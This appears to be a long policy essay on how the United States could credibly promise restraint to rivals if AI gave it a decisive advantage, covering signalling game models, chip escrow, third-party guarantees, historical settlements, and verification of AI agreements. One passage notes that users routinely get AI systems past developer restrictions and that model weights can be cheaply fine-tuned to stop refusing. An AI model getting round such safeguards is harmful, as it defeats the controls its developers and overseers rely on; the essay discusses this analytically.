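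Patrick Porter argued in *A World Imagined*, a 2018 Cato Institute paper, that the United States never bound itself to the rules of the liberal international order, and stretched or broke them when it needed to. Its unwillingness to be bound has become more obvious under Trump. It has withdrawn from UN bodies and from climate and human rights agreements, according to *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026).

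Ikenberry himself now says that the US government is trying to dismantle the order it built. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, an interview with Maben (2026), he expected most of the institutions to survive and noted that the United States cannot formally leave NATO without an act of Congress. But other governments have learned that a president like Trump can return, and he thinks Congress will have to limit presidential power before they trust American commitments again. China has seen the United States abandon agreements with its friends, and as a rival it has even less reason to rely on American promises.

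### Two obstacles for a leader in AI

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI let it do so easily. They do not assume that AI will give any state a decisive advantage, since the fear of one might be enough to make an adversary attack.

American companies build the most advanced AI, but Patell and Guest concentrate on the government because it could buy or take over what the companies develop. Adversaries may also assume the companies and the government have closer ties than they do. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power.

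One obstacle to a credible promise is that power will shift. How the United States behaves now, while other countries can constrain it, may be a poor guide to how it would behave once they couldn't. Financial penalties may also lose their force, because a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied.

The other obstacle is that intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and sitting leaders may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Since no official has ever held that much power, adversaries may assume the worst about how it would be used.

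### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these costs by when the government incurs them and whether its later conduct affects them.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk |
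| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems obey restrictions |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | Chips handed to a third country as a deposit |

Their game shows why sunk and instalment costs cannot reassure anyone by themselves. A leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leader chooses a signal, then the rival either attacks or waits. If it attacks, each side loses c. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and can exploit it. If the leader exploits it, the rival loses L, which is larger than c, while an aggressive leader gains V and a restrained one gains nothing. If the leader does not exploit it, both sides get zero.

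Suppose V is 300, c is 100 and L is 500. The leader ties its hands by making a promise that carries a penalty m if it breaks it. An aggressive leader then keeps the promise only if

m ≥ V

With a penalty of 200, an aggressive leader would still gain 100 by breaking its promise. It makes the promise because the rival would attack a leader that refused. Both kinds of leader therefore make the promise, and the rival learns nothing from it. If the penalty is 300 or more, the rival still can't tell which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to know because neither would gain by breaking the promise.

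The leader might try to prove its good intentions by spending money it will never get back. A restrained leader would spend up to 100 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would spend up to 400, because it would avoid the same war and later gain 300 from domination. Any sum large enough to deter an aggressive leader from doing the same is therefore far more than a restrained leader would spend. Instalment costs, which the leader commits to now and pays over time, fail for the same reason.

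A deposit works like tying the leader's hands, since an aggressive leader holds back if it would otherwise forfeit at least 300. It doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but in the game the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway.

A promise can reveal a leader's type in one case. An aggressive leader may fear that leaving its advantage unused will let a rival catch up. If preventing that is worth at least 100 to it and the penalty for breaking a promise is at least 400, it would rather fight now than make a promise it would have to keep. Its refusal would show that it is aggressive, but the rival would respond by attacking, so the information would not bring peace.

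Changing intentions add another condition. If a restrained leader may turn aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, the rival waits only if

p ≤ c/L

With the same numbers, the rival attacks if it puts that probability above 20 per cent, or above 5 per cent if it would lose 2,000 instead of 500 under domination. Patell and Guest apply this limit to their result for tied hands, but a penalty of at least V would restrain a leader even after it had turned aggressive. The limit therefore matters only when the penalty is too small, or when V has grown by the time the leader has to decide.

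In practice, the penalty would probably be too small. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. A dominant state might not need the cooperation that others could withhold. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, but Patell and Guest doubt this loss would be enough to deter it.

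The game makes the effect of a penalty look more abrupt than it would be. In the game, a penalty achieves nothing until it reaches 300, when it solves the problem, because everyone knows exactly what V is. A real rival would have to guess V, so each increase in the penalty would make it seem somewhat less likely to the rival that the leader would gain by breaking its promise. This is a good reason to combine several weak measures.

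### Measures available now

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Private assurances are easy to give, so they are weak evidence of a state's intentions, but regular talks let each new government renew them and help the leading state notice if a rival has stopped believing them. Appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty might also help a little, though nobody can be sure how those officials would behave with far more power.

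The United States could also build restraint into its AI systems. Developers write model specifications, which describe how a system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest that these specifications include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Even an easily evaded rule would be some evidence of American intentions. A system that reliably refused to help destroy another state would be a much stronger commitment, because it would take that option away from its owner.

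Nobody knows how to make a system that reliable. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. China would need to know that nobody had altered the model since it was last checked, and that no unrestricted model was running in a secret data centre. Even a model that refused to design weapons could help with general research that engineers later used to build them. Limits on a model's abilities, including those enforced by hardware, have the same weakness.

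A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor. Developers could try to make each generation pass the restriction on to the next, but a rule that nobody could remove would be dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and the same technique could make bad principles permanent.

The United States and China would also have to agree on what sovereignty means. China claims Taiwan, so a sovereignty rule that satisfied Beijing might forbid an American AI system from helping to defend the island. A narrower rule against threatening another government's survival would be easier to accept.

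Rules for the government's own use of AI could make a specification harder to ignore. They could require the government to change the specification only through a public process, audit any removal of its restrictions, and let very few people use the unrestricted version of the AI. These rules would slow and embarrass a president who wanted to break the promise, but probably wouldn't do much more.

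A leading state will find it hardest to reassure rivals about new weapons, because most of the work on them is secret. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs. For some of these, the defence secretary can waive normal reporting to Congress and inform only a few committee leaders and staff. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons derived from AI, and promising to use these weapons only in response to aggression.

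However, more oversight in Washington would not let Beijing see the weapons. Beijing would have to trust the members of Congress who were told about them to object if they were misused. The reform might also convince Beijing that powerful AI weapons were close, which could speed up the race or even provoke an attack.

Congress could take a larger part in decisions to use force. Presidents have often acted without its approval, as in the air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike (an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation) would give opponents of the strike a chance to stop it and make it politically riskier for the president to ignore them.

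The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could take less time and involve no troops. Covert action is another gap, since existing law can leave most of Congress uninformed about it indefinitely. Congress has not passed any of the recent war powers reform bills that Patell and Guest describe. Even if it did, a future Congress might approve of domination.

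### Escrow, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider three more ambitious mechanisms. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today and are unsure whether it should.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold something valuable and return it only if the United States kept its promise. Money would be a poor choice because, if it were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack. Chips might work better because American companies could keep using them remotely while the chips stayed in a country that the United States did not control. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

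The deposit would have to be large enough to deter the United States from breaking its promise but small enough for American politicians to accept, and its value might change quickly. Suppose an aggressive leading state would gain 300 from exploiting a decisive advantage and lose 50 from the damage to its reputation. Forfeiting chips worth 250 would cancel the remaining gain. If AI then made chips so easy to produce that replacing them cost only 100, the state would gain 150 by breaking its promise. The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, but it would have to keep choosing to do so even as it needed an agreement less.

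A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this risk by being ready to destroy them at the first sign of an attack. The United States would then have to strike its adversary and the host at the same time, which would be harder than striking the adversary alone.

The United States could instead build weapons that can fire only after detecting an attack by someone else. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such "active shields" in the 1980s. A rival would need to know that the weapons really had this restriction, that nobody could remove it, and that they made up most of the American arsenal, since the United States could otherwise attack with its other weapons.

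Either side might also deceive the sensors. The United States could fake an incoming attack to unlock its weapons, while a rival could hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler restriction, such as disabling a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace, would be harder to fool because the missile would only need to determine its own location.

Even perfectly reliable shields could make a rival less secure. A missile defence that could only shoot down incoming missiles could not be used to attack, but it could protect the United States from retaliation for an attack with other weapons. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues discuss fear this kind of defence.

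The third mechanism would punish a first strike automatically. For example, a switch might cut the power to the attacker's important military data centres, or lock its weapons and financial systems. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a partly automatic process for restoring UN sanctions, but a mechanism that disabled a great power's military would be far more drastic.

A mechanism that disables the United States if it attacks a rival could be triggered without an attack or fail to stop a real one. A rival might fake evidence of an American attack and disable the United States when it had done nothing wrong. If the designers added an override to prevent this, an aggressive government could use it to escape punishment. The United States could also build new AI systems outside the mechanism, and a first strike might succeed before the penalty took effect.

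### How much reassurance would be enough

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint would be hard to demonstrate to an adversary confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use that advantage to destroy it. Demonstrating restraint might take both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. But they think real adversaries are likely to be much less certain, which would make weaker measures more useful.

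In the game, the rival loses 100 if it attacks and 500 if it is dominated, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. Suppose Beijing sees a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible. If it is possible, Beijing sees a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will use it to destroy China. Multiplied together, these put the chance of domination at about 25 per cent, so Beijing attacks.

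If measures of restraint convinced Beijing that there was only a 45 per cent chance that a dominant United States would destroy it, the overall chance would fall to about 19 per cent and Beijing would wait. If Beijing were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the overall chance would be 45 per cent even with those measures, and Beijing would attack.

Policymakers may not stay skeptical about AI. Rendall and colleagues expect them to dismiss a decisive advantage as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, but also think a state might risk nuclear war to prevent one, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A leading state should therefore start showing restraint before its rivals become alarmed. The measures might not have to be permanent, because a rival that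 expects to catch up only needs protection until it does.

Preventing war is also easier than preventing other forms of defection. If a secret training run would cost the lagging state 25 and have an even chance of averting domination, it would be worthwhile whenever that state put the chance of domination above 10 per cent. Beijing would therefore still have reason to cheat at 19 per cent, even though the same measures had persuaded it not to attack.

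### Restraint in other strategies

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also limit its use of new AI capabilities to avoid appearing to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone, and would combine these promises with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger defences against its dangers.

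This plan relies on superintelligence arriving through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will. If that is right, the leader has less to gain at each step by breaking its word, and rivals can watch how it uses small advantages before it has large ones. Sudden progress would give them no such record. Even with gradual progress, an aggressive leader could behave well while it waited for a larger advantage.

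RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that relies on resilience instead of promises. The United States would try to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Greater resilience might even worry a lagging state that had counted on sabotage to punish a broken promise.

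Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" differently in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. In their view, nuclear deterrence still protects the United States, so China's pursuit of AI is not an existential threat to it. They would therefore rely less on trade restrictions and more on partnerships that secure the chips and minerals American companies need.

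Such a policy would not bind anyone, since the next president could reverse it. But a government that felt secure without dominating China would have less to gain from dominating it. That would lower V, so a smaller penalty would be enough to make the government's promise credible.

### The objection that restraint concedes too much

Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest reply that the purpose is to protect the United States from a very damaging war. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even when this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

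How convincing this is depends on the risk of war and on what the leader wants. In the game, a restrained leader gives up nothing by binding itself, so even a small risk of attack justifies it. An aggressive leader gives up 300, so it does better by not binding itself if it thinks the probability that its rival would attack is below 75 per cent. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of preventive war to be low, so aggressive leaders, whom other states have most reason to fear, may also be the hardest to persuade.

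A state that can make binding promises could also face more demands for them. An adversary might threaten to attack unless the United States bound itself on other matters. Patell and Guest leave open how to limit such commitments to reasonable ones, such as respecting sovereignty.

A lagging state could object that restraint by the leader concedes too little. The leader would let it survive, but could still cut off its access to chips, dictate terms of trade or take most of the gains from AI. In the ten-year example, the lagging state preferred peace only if it could count on about 17 of each later year's 100, and a promise not to destroy it would not guarantee any of that.

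## Guarantees by third parties

A lagging state that doubts the leader's promises could ask a third party to guarantee them. A third-party guarantee is an outsider's promise to protect a party to an agreement or to punish whoever breaks it. It matters most when keeping the agreement makes one side vulnerable. If two armed groups agree to disarm and one hands over its weapons first, the other can attack it at little risk. Disarming on the same day helps only if each group is sure the other has not hidden any weapons.

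Suppose a state would gain G by cheating. A guarantor would detect this with probability d, then act with probability a, and its action would cost the cheat H. The state has no reason to cheat as long as

d × a × H ≥ G

If a state would gain 100 by cheating and the penalty is 300, with an 80 per cent chance of detection and a 50 per cent chance that the guarantor then acts, the expected penalty is 120 and the agreement holds. If the chance that the guarantor acts falls to 30 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 72 and the state cheats, even though the chance of detection and the size of the penalty have not changed.

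### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended in negotiation, compared with 20 per cent of civil wars. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) attributes the difference to disarmament. States that make peace can withdraw behind their borders and keep their armies, while a government and its rebels have to merge theirs when no court or neutral police force can enforce the deal. Disarming in stages doesn't remove the danger, because each side can wait to attack until the other can no longer defend itself. Even a plan that is 95 per cent safe may look too dangerous to people who expect a massacre if it fails.

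Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended in those years. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them, and eight of these talks produced a settlement that lasted at least five years. Outsiders had guaranteed six of the eight settlements, and no guaranteed settlement failed. Of the eleven negotiations without a guarantee, only two succeeded, in Colombia and Yemen, where the warring parties had no organised armies of their own to disband. Long and deadly wars were also more likely to end in a settlement, but this link was much weaker than the link with guarantees. Mediation and ethnic divisions made no clear difference.

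The guarantees ranged from the Ethiopian emperor's word, in Sudan in 1972, to 14,000 American troops, in Lebanon in 1958. Weak guarantees were enough where the settlement left each side some strength of its own. In Sudan, northerners and southerners shared the army's southern command equally. In Zimbabwe in 1979, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers. The white settlers kept control of the air force and could leave for Britain as dual citizens. Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) concludes that combatants carry out a settlement if they get both outside protection while they disarm and a guaranteed share of the first postwar government.

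This perfect record is partly due to how Walter classified the cases. A very large foreign force counted as a guarantee if it brought peace, so one that didn't would not have counted as a failed guarantee. This affects two of the six guaranteed settlements. Five years is also a short test, and Sudan's settlement collapsed after eleven. Walter dates the end of Lebanon's civil war to 1976, under a mainly Syrian force, but most histories say the war lasted from 1975 to 1990. Outsiders may also have preferred to guarantee deals that already looked likely to hold.

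It is also unclear whether a guarantee has to be forceful, and *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions Walter on this point. Nicaragua's 1989 settlement relied on 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, who could not have stopped a determined army.

### Hard cases and easy cases

Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) examines 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars since the Second World War. Fighting resumed after 42 per cent of the periods without peacekeepers and 39 per cent of those with them, so at first glance peacekeepers seem to make little difference.

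This comparison has the same selection problem as the one between imposed and negotiated settlements, because governments do not send peacekeepers to wars at random. Suppose that 60 per cent of hard cases return to war without peacekeepers and 40 per cent with them, while for easy cases the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Peacekeepers then reduce the risk of war in both kinds of case. But if they go to 80 hard cases and 20 easy ones, and another 20 hard cases and 80 easy ones get none, war resumes in 34 per cent of the cases with peacekeepers and only 28 per cent of those without. If they instead go to the group with 20 hard cases and 80 easy ones, the figures are 16 and 52 per cent, and peacekeepers look far more effective than they are.

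Fortna found that peacekeepers mostly went where peace was harder to keep. Peace tends to last longer after one side wins, and peacekeepers went to only 11 per cent of wars that ended in victory, compared with more than 78 per cent of those that ended in an informal truce. With controls for how each war ended, its length and death toll, the country's wealth and several other factors, the risk of another war was almost 70 per cent lower while peacekeepers were present in the period since 1989. Giving them credit for peace that continued after they left raises the estimate to 84 per cent. For the whole period from 1947, the estimated reduction while they were present was only about 30 per cent and could be due to chance.

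Since 1989, traditional missions, which are lightly armed and have both sides' consent, have reduced the risk by an estimated 86 per cent, and small observer missions by 81 per cent. Missions authorised to impose peace by force reduced it by just under half. The estimates for each type of mission are imprecise, but they suggest that a guarantor can do a lot of good just by showing each side what the other is doing. The controls cover only what researchers can measure, so if governments stay away from missions they privately judge hopeless, the estimates will still overstate the effect of peacekeeping.

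The evidence on wars between states is more divided. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna studied about fifty ceasefires between states after 1945 and found that peace lasted longer where the terms included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions to settle disputes or explicit guarantees by outsiders. Lo and colleagues, whose data went back to 1914, found almost no such benefit.

### Why great powers are different

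An AI agreement would leave China less exposed than a rebel army that has handed in its weapons. Walter notes that states often risk cooperating because a well-armed state that is betrayed can be no worse off than before it signed. This is only partly true of AI. If China stopped frontier research while the United States secretly continued, China would keep its nuclear missiles but fall further behind in AI. Its exposure would grow as long as the cheating lasted. A guarantor in a civil war may be able to leave once the new army is working, but an AI guarantor might have to stay alert for decades.

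A third party guaranteeing an AI agreement would be much weaker than the states it was watching. According to Walter, a credible guarantor has its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. Syria could occupy Lebanon, and Britain was far stronger than Zimbabwe. No country is that much stronger than the United States or China. Fortna found that peacekeepers also tend to avoid countries with large armies. India, Nigeria and Mexico have resisted peacekeeping in their own conflicts while taking part in missions elsewhere. The civil-war studies therefore contain very few cases of an outsider policing a strong state.

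### Deals made under pressure

Outsiders often push the parties into a deal as well as protecting it afterwards. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared mediation styles in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation, in which the mediator uses threats and rewards, did the most to produce formal agreements.

An outsider's threat can persuade a government to sign a deal but later become too weak to make it comply. Suppose a government expects 30 from fighting on, and a deal offers it 20. It signs because an outsider threatens sanctions that would reduce its gain from fighting by 15. Once the outsider loses interest and the expected loss from sanctions falls below 10, the government again gains more by fighting than by keeping the deal.

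*Making and Keeping Peace* (Werner and Yuen, 2005) found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently gone one way, which made it clearer what terms each side could expect. Werner and Yuen suggest that the right terms may matter more than the rewards and penalties attached to them. *Agreement without Peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) likewise found that mediation helps adversaries settle at first but can make the agreement less durable as the mediator's influence fades.

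Rwanda is the worst example in Beardsley's later essay, *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (2013). Foreign governments pressed for the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force, which arrived slowly and was weaker than expected. Hutu extremists excluded from the talks took advantage, and the genocide followed in 1994. Pressure can still be worthwhile when it stops mass killing, as NATO's bombing and American diplomacy did in Bosnia in 1995. But few governments will guarantee a peace indefinitely, partly because those able to do so are usually far from the fighting.

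Other researchers dispute how general the problem is. Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, reanalysed the evidence on crises and found that manipulative mediation was associated with more stability than no mediation, though the benefit faded after several years. Beardsley (2021), in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, replied that the evidence still supported almost all the original implications, but accepted that gentler mediation helped less than the first analysis had suggested. Both sides expect the effect of pressure to weaken with time.

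The kind of pressure seems to matter too. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2019) matched similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without pressure. Ceasefires were more likely to break down under diplomatic pressure, while peace tended to last longer under military pressure. Economic pressure had no lasting effect. The proposed explanation is that military pressure makes another war harmful enough that a dissatisfied state would rather renegotiate.

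Pushing lagging states into a lasting AI agreement would be difficult. Nobody can safely put military pressure on China, and middle powers are more likely to face diplomatic and economic pressure, such as tighter chip licences. If a government signed because of pressure, that pressure would have to continue to keep it in the agreement for as long as the terms were worse than its alternatives.

### What Ukraine was promised

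Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. It agreed to send them to Russia, and the last ones left in 1996. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, American aid and the Budapest Memorandum, which Russia, Britain and the United States signed with it in December 1994.

The three governments promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and to refrain from force and economic coercion against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about their commitments. None promised to defend Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" in the English text because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment, but the Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that means "guarantees".

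Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In both years it vetoed UN Security Council resolutions against its actions. Vladimir Putin suggested in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state and that Russia had signed nothing with that state.

Many Ukrainians believe that their country gave up a nuclear deterrent for a worthless promise. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed nuclear weapons to keep Russia out. Others reply that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent, since Moscow controlled the launch codes, and that it would have lost the Western support it needed if it had seized control of the weapons. Britain and the United States also sent far more help after 2022 than the Budapest Memorandum required.

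We cannot know whether a nuclear-armed Ukraine would have avoided invasion, but the memorandum's faults as a guarantee are easier to identify. One of the states giving the assurances was the most likely attacker, and the other two had set no penalty in advance and given no one anything of value to hold as security. Detection was not a problem, because everyone could see the tanks.

### Libya's disarmament

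In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011, as Gaddafi's forces advanced on rebels in Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. Britain and the United States joined the bombing that followed, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

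Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's government said the 2003 bargain had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. Another interpretation is that the bargain had little to do with the intervention. Libya was years from a bomb in 2003, with some of its equipment still in crates, and nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own people. If he had kept the programme, someone might have attacked it long before it produced a weapon.

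The second account is probably closer to what happened, but a cautious government could still take the first as a warning. Libya's better relations with the West lasted little more than seven years, and the states that turned against it faced no penalty under the deal. China abstained from the Security Council vote and later objected, as Russia did, that NATO had gone beyond protecting civilians, so it has its own reasons to doubt that a limited mandate would stay limited.

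### Who could guarantee an AI agreement?

An AI agreement has four plausible kinds of guarantor, and each has a serious weakness.

| Guarantor | Could it detect a breach? | Could it hurt the violator? | Would it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Through inspectors or members' intelligence | Yes, with sanctions or force | Not against a permanent member |
| International agency | Yes, at sites it can enter | Hardly, unless it holds assets | It could report a breach, but governments decide what follows |
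| Middle powers | Partly, from orders, servicing and electricity use | Slowly by withholding supplies; quickly at data centres they host | Doubtful against the United States |
| United States and China | Better than anyone else | Yes, if the violator is weaker | Not against themselves |

The Security Council has the widest legal powers, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. It could punish Malaysia or Brazil for hosting a secret training run, but the United States and China would each block punishment for their own secret runs. The Council could therefore enforce an agreement against most lagging states without being able to protect them from the leader. China could veto UN sanctions against itself, but its veto would not protect it from American AI.

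An international agency would be better at finding breaches than at punishing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. That fifteen-month delay is about twice Finke's estimate of the American lead over China. An AI agency could respond faster if it controlled a resource, such as a shared data centre, from which it could exclude a violator. It would still need a host country that the violator could not easily intimidate.

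Middle powers already have some means of monitoring and enforcing an agreement. ASML knows where its machines are and helps to maintain them, and makers of advanced memory can see large orders, but these companies would learn little about what a developer was doing with its chips. Withholding supplies would leave the violator's existing chips running, so a state a few months from a breakthrough could ignore the penalty. A country that hosted data centres could cut their power within hours, but a leading state would probably keep its most important projects at home.

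A bigger problem is that these countries may not be willing to act. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington influence over their sale. The Dutch government has kept the most advanced machines out of China for years, so it has little left to threaten Beijing with. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but it could hardly be a neutral guarantor while China claims it and the United States arms it. Beijing would expect that such a group, which has already punished China, would probably never punish the United States.

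These countries might do more by promising to help the country harmed by a breach. If the United States broke the agreement, they could sell China the equipment they now withhold. This would help China without anyone having to coerce Washington, though Washington could try to block the sales through its control of American parts. New machines would also take years to produce many chips, so the promise would help only if someone discovered the breach early.

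A group of guarantors also has to coordinate, which Beardsley considers especially difficult after a conflict when several outsiders have pressed for the deal. If a guarantee needs three suppliers to act, and each would independently do so with probability 0.8, the chance that all three act is only 51 per cent. If any one of them could do enough damage alone, the chance that at least one acts is 99 per cent. A supply chain with several indispensable firms is closer to the second case. But the suppliers' decisions would not be independent, because American pressure could make all three back down.

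The United States and China, the two leaders, would be the strongest guarantors for other states. They have the best intelligence and could deny a violator chips, cloud services or access to their markets. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain offered something similar in 1968. They said they would seek immediate Security Council action to help any non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that faced nuclear attack, but any of the three could have vetoed that action.

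A joint guarantee by two rival governments would protect Brazil from a secret AI project in another middle power, but not from the guarantors. Their rivalry would give weaker states some protection from them, since each would like to expose the other's cheating. That protection would disappear if the two governments agreed to dominate everyone else, or if one pulled far enough ahead to ignore the other.

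### Acting before the lead is too large

No outsider can coerce a state that has a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose the leader's gain from breaking its promises rises from 100 to 400, while the damage outsiders can do to it falls from 300 to 50. Even if outsiders were certain to detect the breach and act, the leader would still gain 350 overall. Patell and Guest point out that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which assumes that other states will have further chances to respond.

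A guarantor has to be in place while the leading state can still be hurt, and it has to hold something the leader would still value later, such as chips in escrow. It would also have to act on early signs, such as a refusal to admit inspectors or a missed transfer of technology, because by the time the leader attacked a rival it might be too late to respond. But a guarantor that seized a deposit over an honest mistake could destroy an agreement that both sides wanted to keep, and a leader that feared this would deposit less.

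The settlements in Sudan and Zimbabwe suggest that a lagging state should also bargain to keep as much of its own strength as it can. If it kept its own chips, engineers and nuclear forces, it would need an outsider only to delay the leader, not to defeat it. A guarantor that could delay the leader by six months would greatly help a state that was seven months behind, but would do very little for one that was five years behind.

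## Detecting and punishing violations

A lagging state that must respond to a violation alone needs to learn of it early, and so does an outsider who can only delay the violator. The reliability they need from inspections depends partly on how much members gain from the agreement.

Let C be the value to a state of complying, W the value of cheating successfully and P the value of cheating and getting caught. If q is the chance that others catch it in time, the state complies as long as

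C ≥ (1 − q)W + qP

Suppose a state gets 100 if it cheats without being caught in time (W) and 10 if it is caught (P). If complying is worth 30, the chance of being caught in time has to be at least 0.78 to deter cheating. If complying is worth 50, about 0.56 is enough. Better terms therefore reduce the inspection an agreement needs, and so does harsher punishment. If a state caught cheating lost 50 instead of keeping 10, a chance of 0.47 would deter it even with complying worth only 30.

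Better terms help much less when cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage, or stop a rival from getting one. If successful cheating is worth 1,000, the required chance of detection is 0.98 when complying is worth 30 and still 0.96 when complying is worth 50, and no inspectorate could promise either. A leading state therefore has another reason to show restraint, because a lagging state has less to gain from a secret programme if it does not expect to end up at the leader's mercy.

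### Breakout time

Catching a violator helps only if the other members still have time to respond. Breakout time is the time a violator needs, once it starts cheating, to gain an advantage others cannot undo. The other members have to notice the cheating, agree on what they have seen and carry out an effective response before that time runs out.

Suppose a secret project needs eight months, inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding it in any month, and the other members need three months to respond. Inspectors must then find the project within its first five months, and the chance that they do, q, is 0.67. That is high enough for a state to comply if complying is worth 50 to it, but not if it is worth 30. Cutting the response time to one month raises q to 0.79, which is enough in both cases. If better algorithms then shorten the project to four months, q drops to 0.49, which is too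 low in both cases.

The leader's breakout time is probably shorter than that of a state seven months behind, which has to catch up before it can pull ahead. Identical inspections would give the leader more warning of a breakout than its rival would get. A lagging state has good reason to ask for faster and more frequent checks on the leader than it accepts itself.

### What inspectors can check

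Inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and find any undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of doing this. One uses security features inside AI chips, two attach outside devices to the chips or their network, and the other three are whistleblowing, staff interviews and spying.

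| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power records | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now | Miss small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Usable now | Needs many inspectors; not continuous |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Secret projects of any kind | Usable now | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
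| Chip registries and location checks | Chips that have gone missing | Near-term | Older chips may be missing from the records |
| Sensors on the power supply | Training disguised as other work | Laboratory tests | The operator can corrupt the baseline |
| Network taps | Which computations a cluster ran | Early pilots | Analysis of the traffic is unsolved |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Years away | Rivals may not trust the manufacturer |

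Hidden data centres are the hardest problem if the cap is low. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip slightly older than the H200) or their equivalent. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from one analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried hard might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

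Sales records narrow the search. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the number of untraced chips to around a million.

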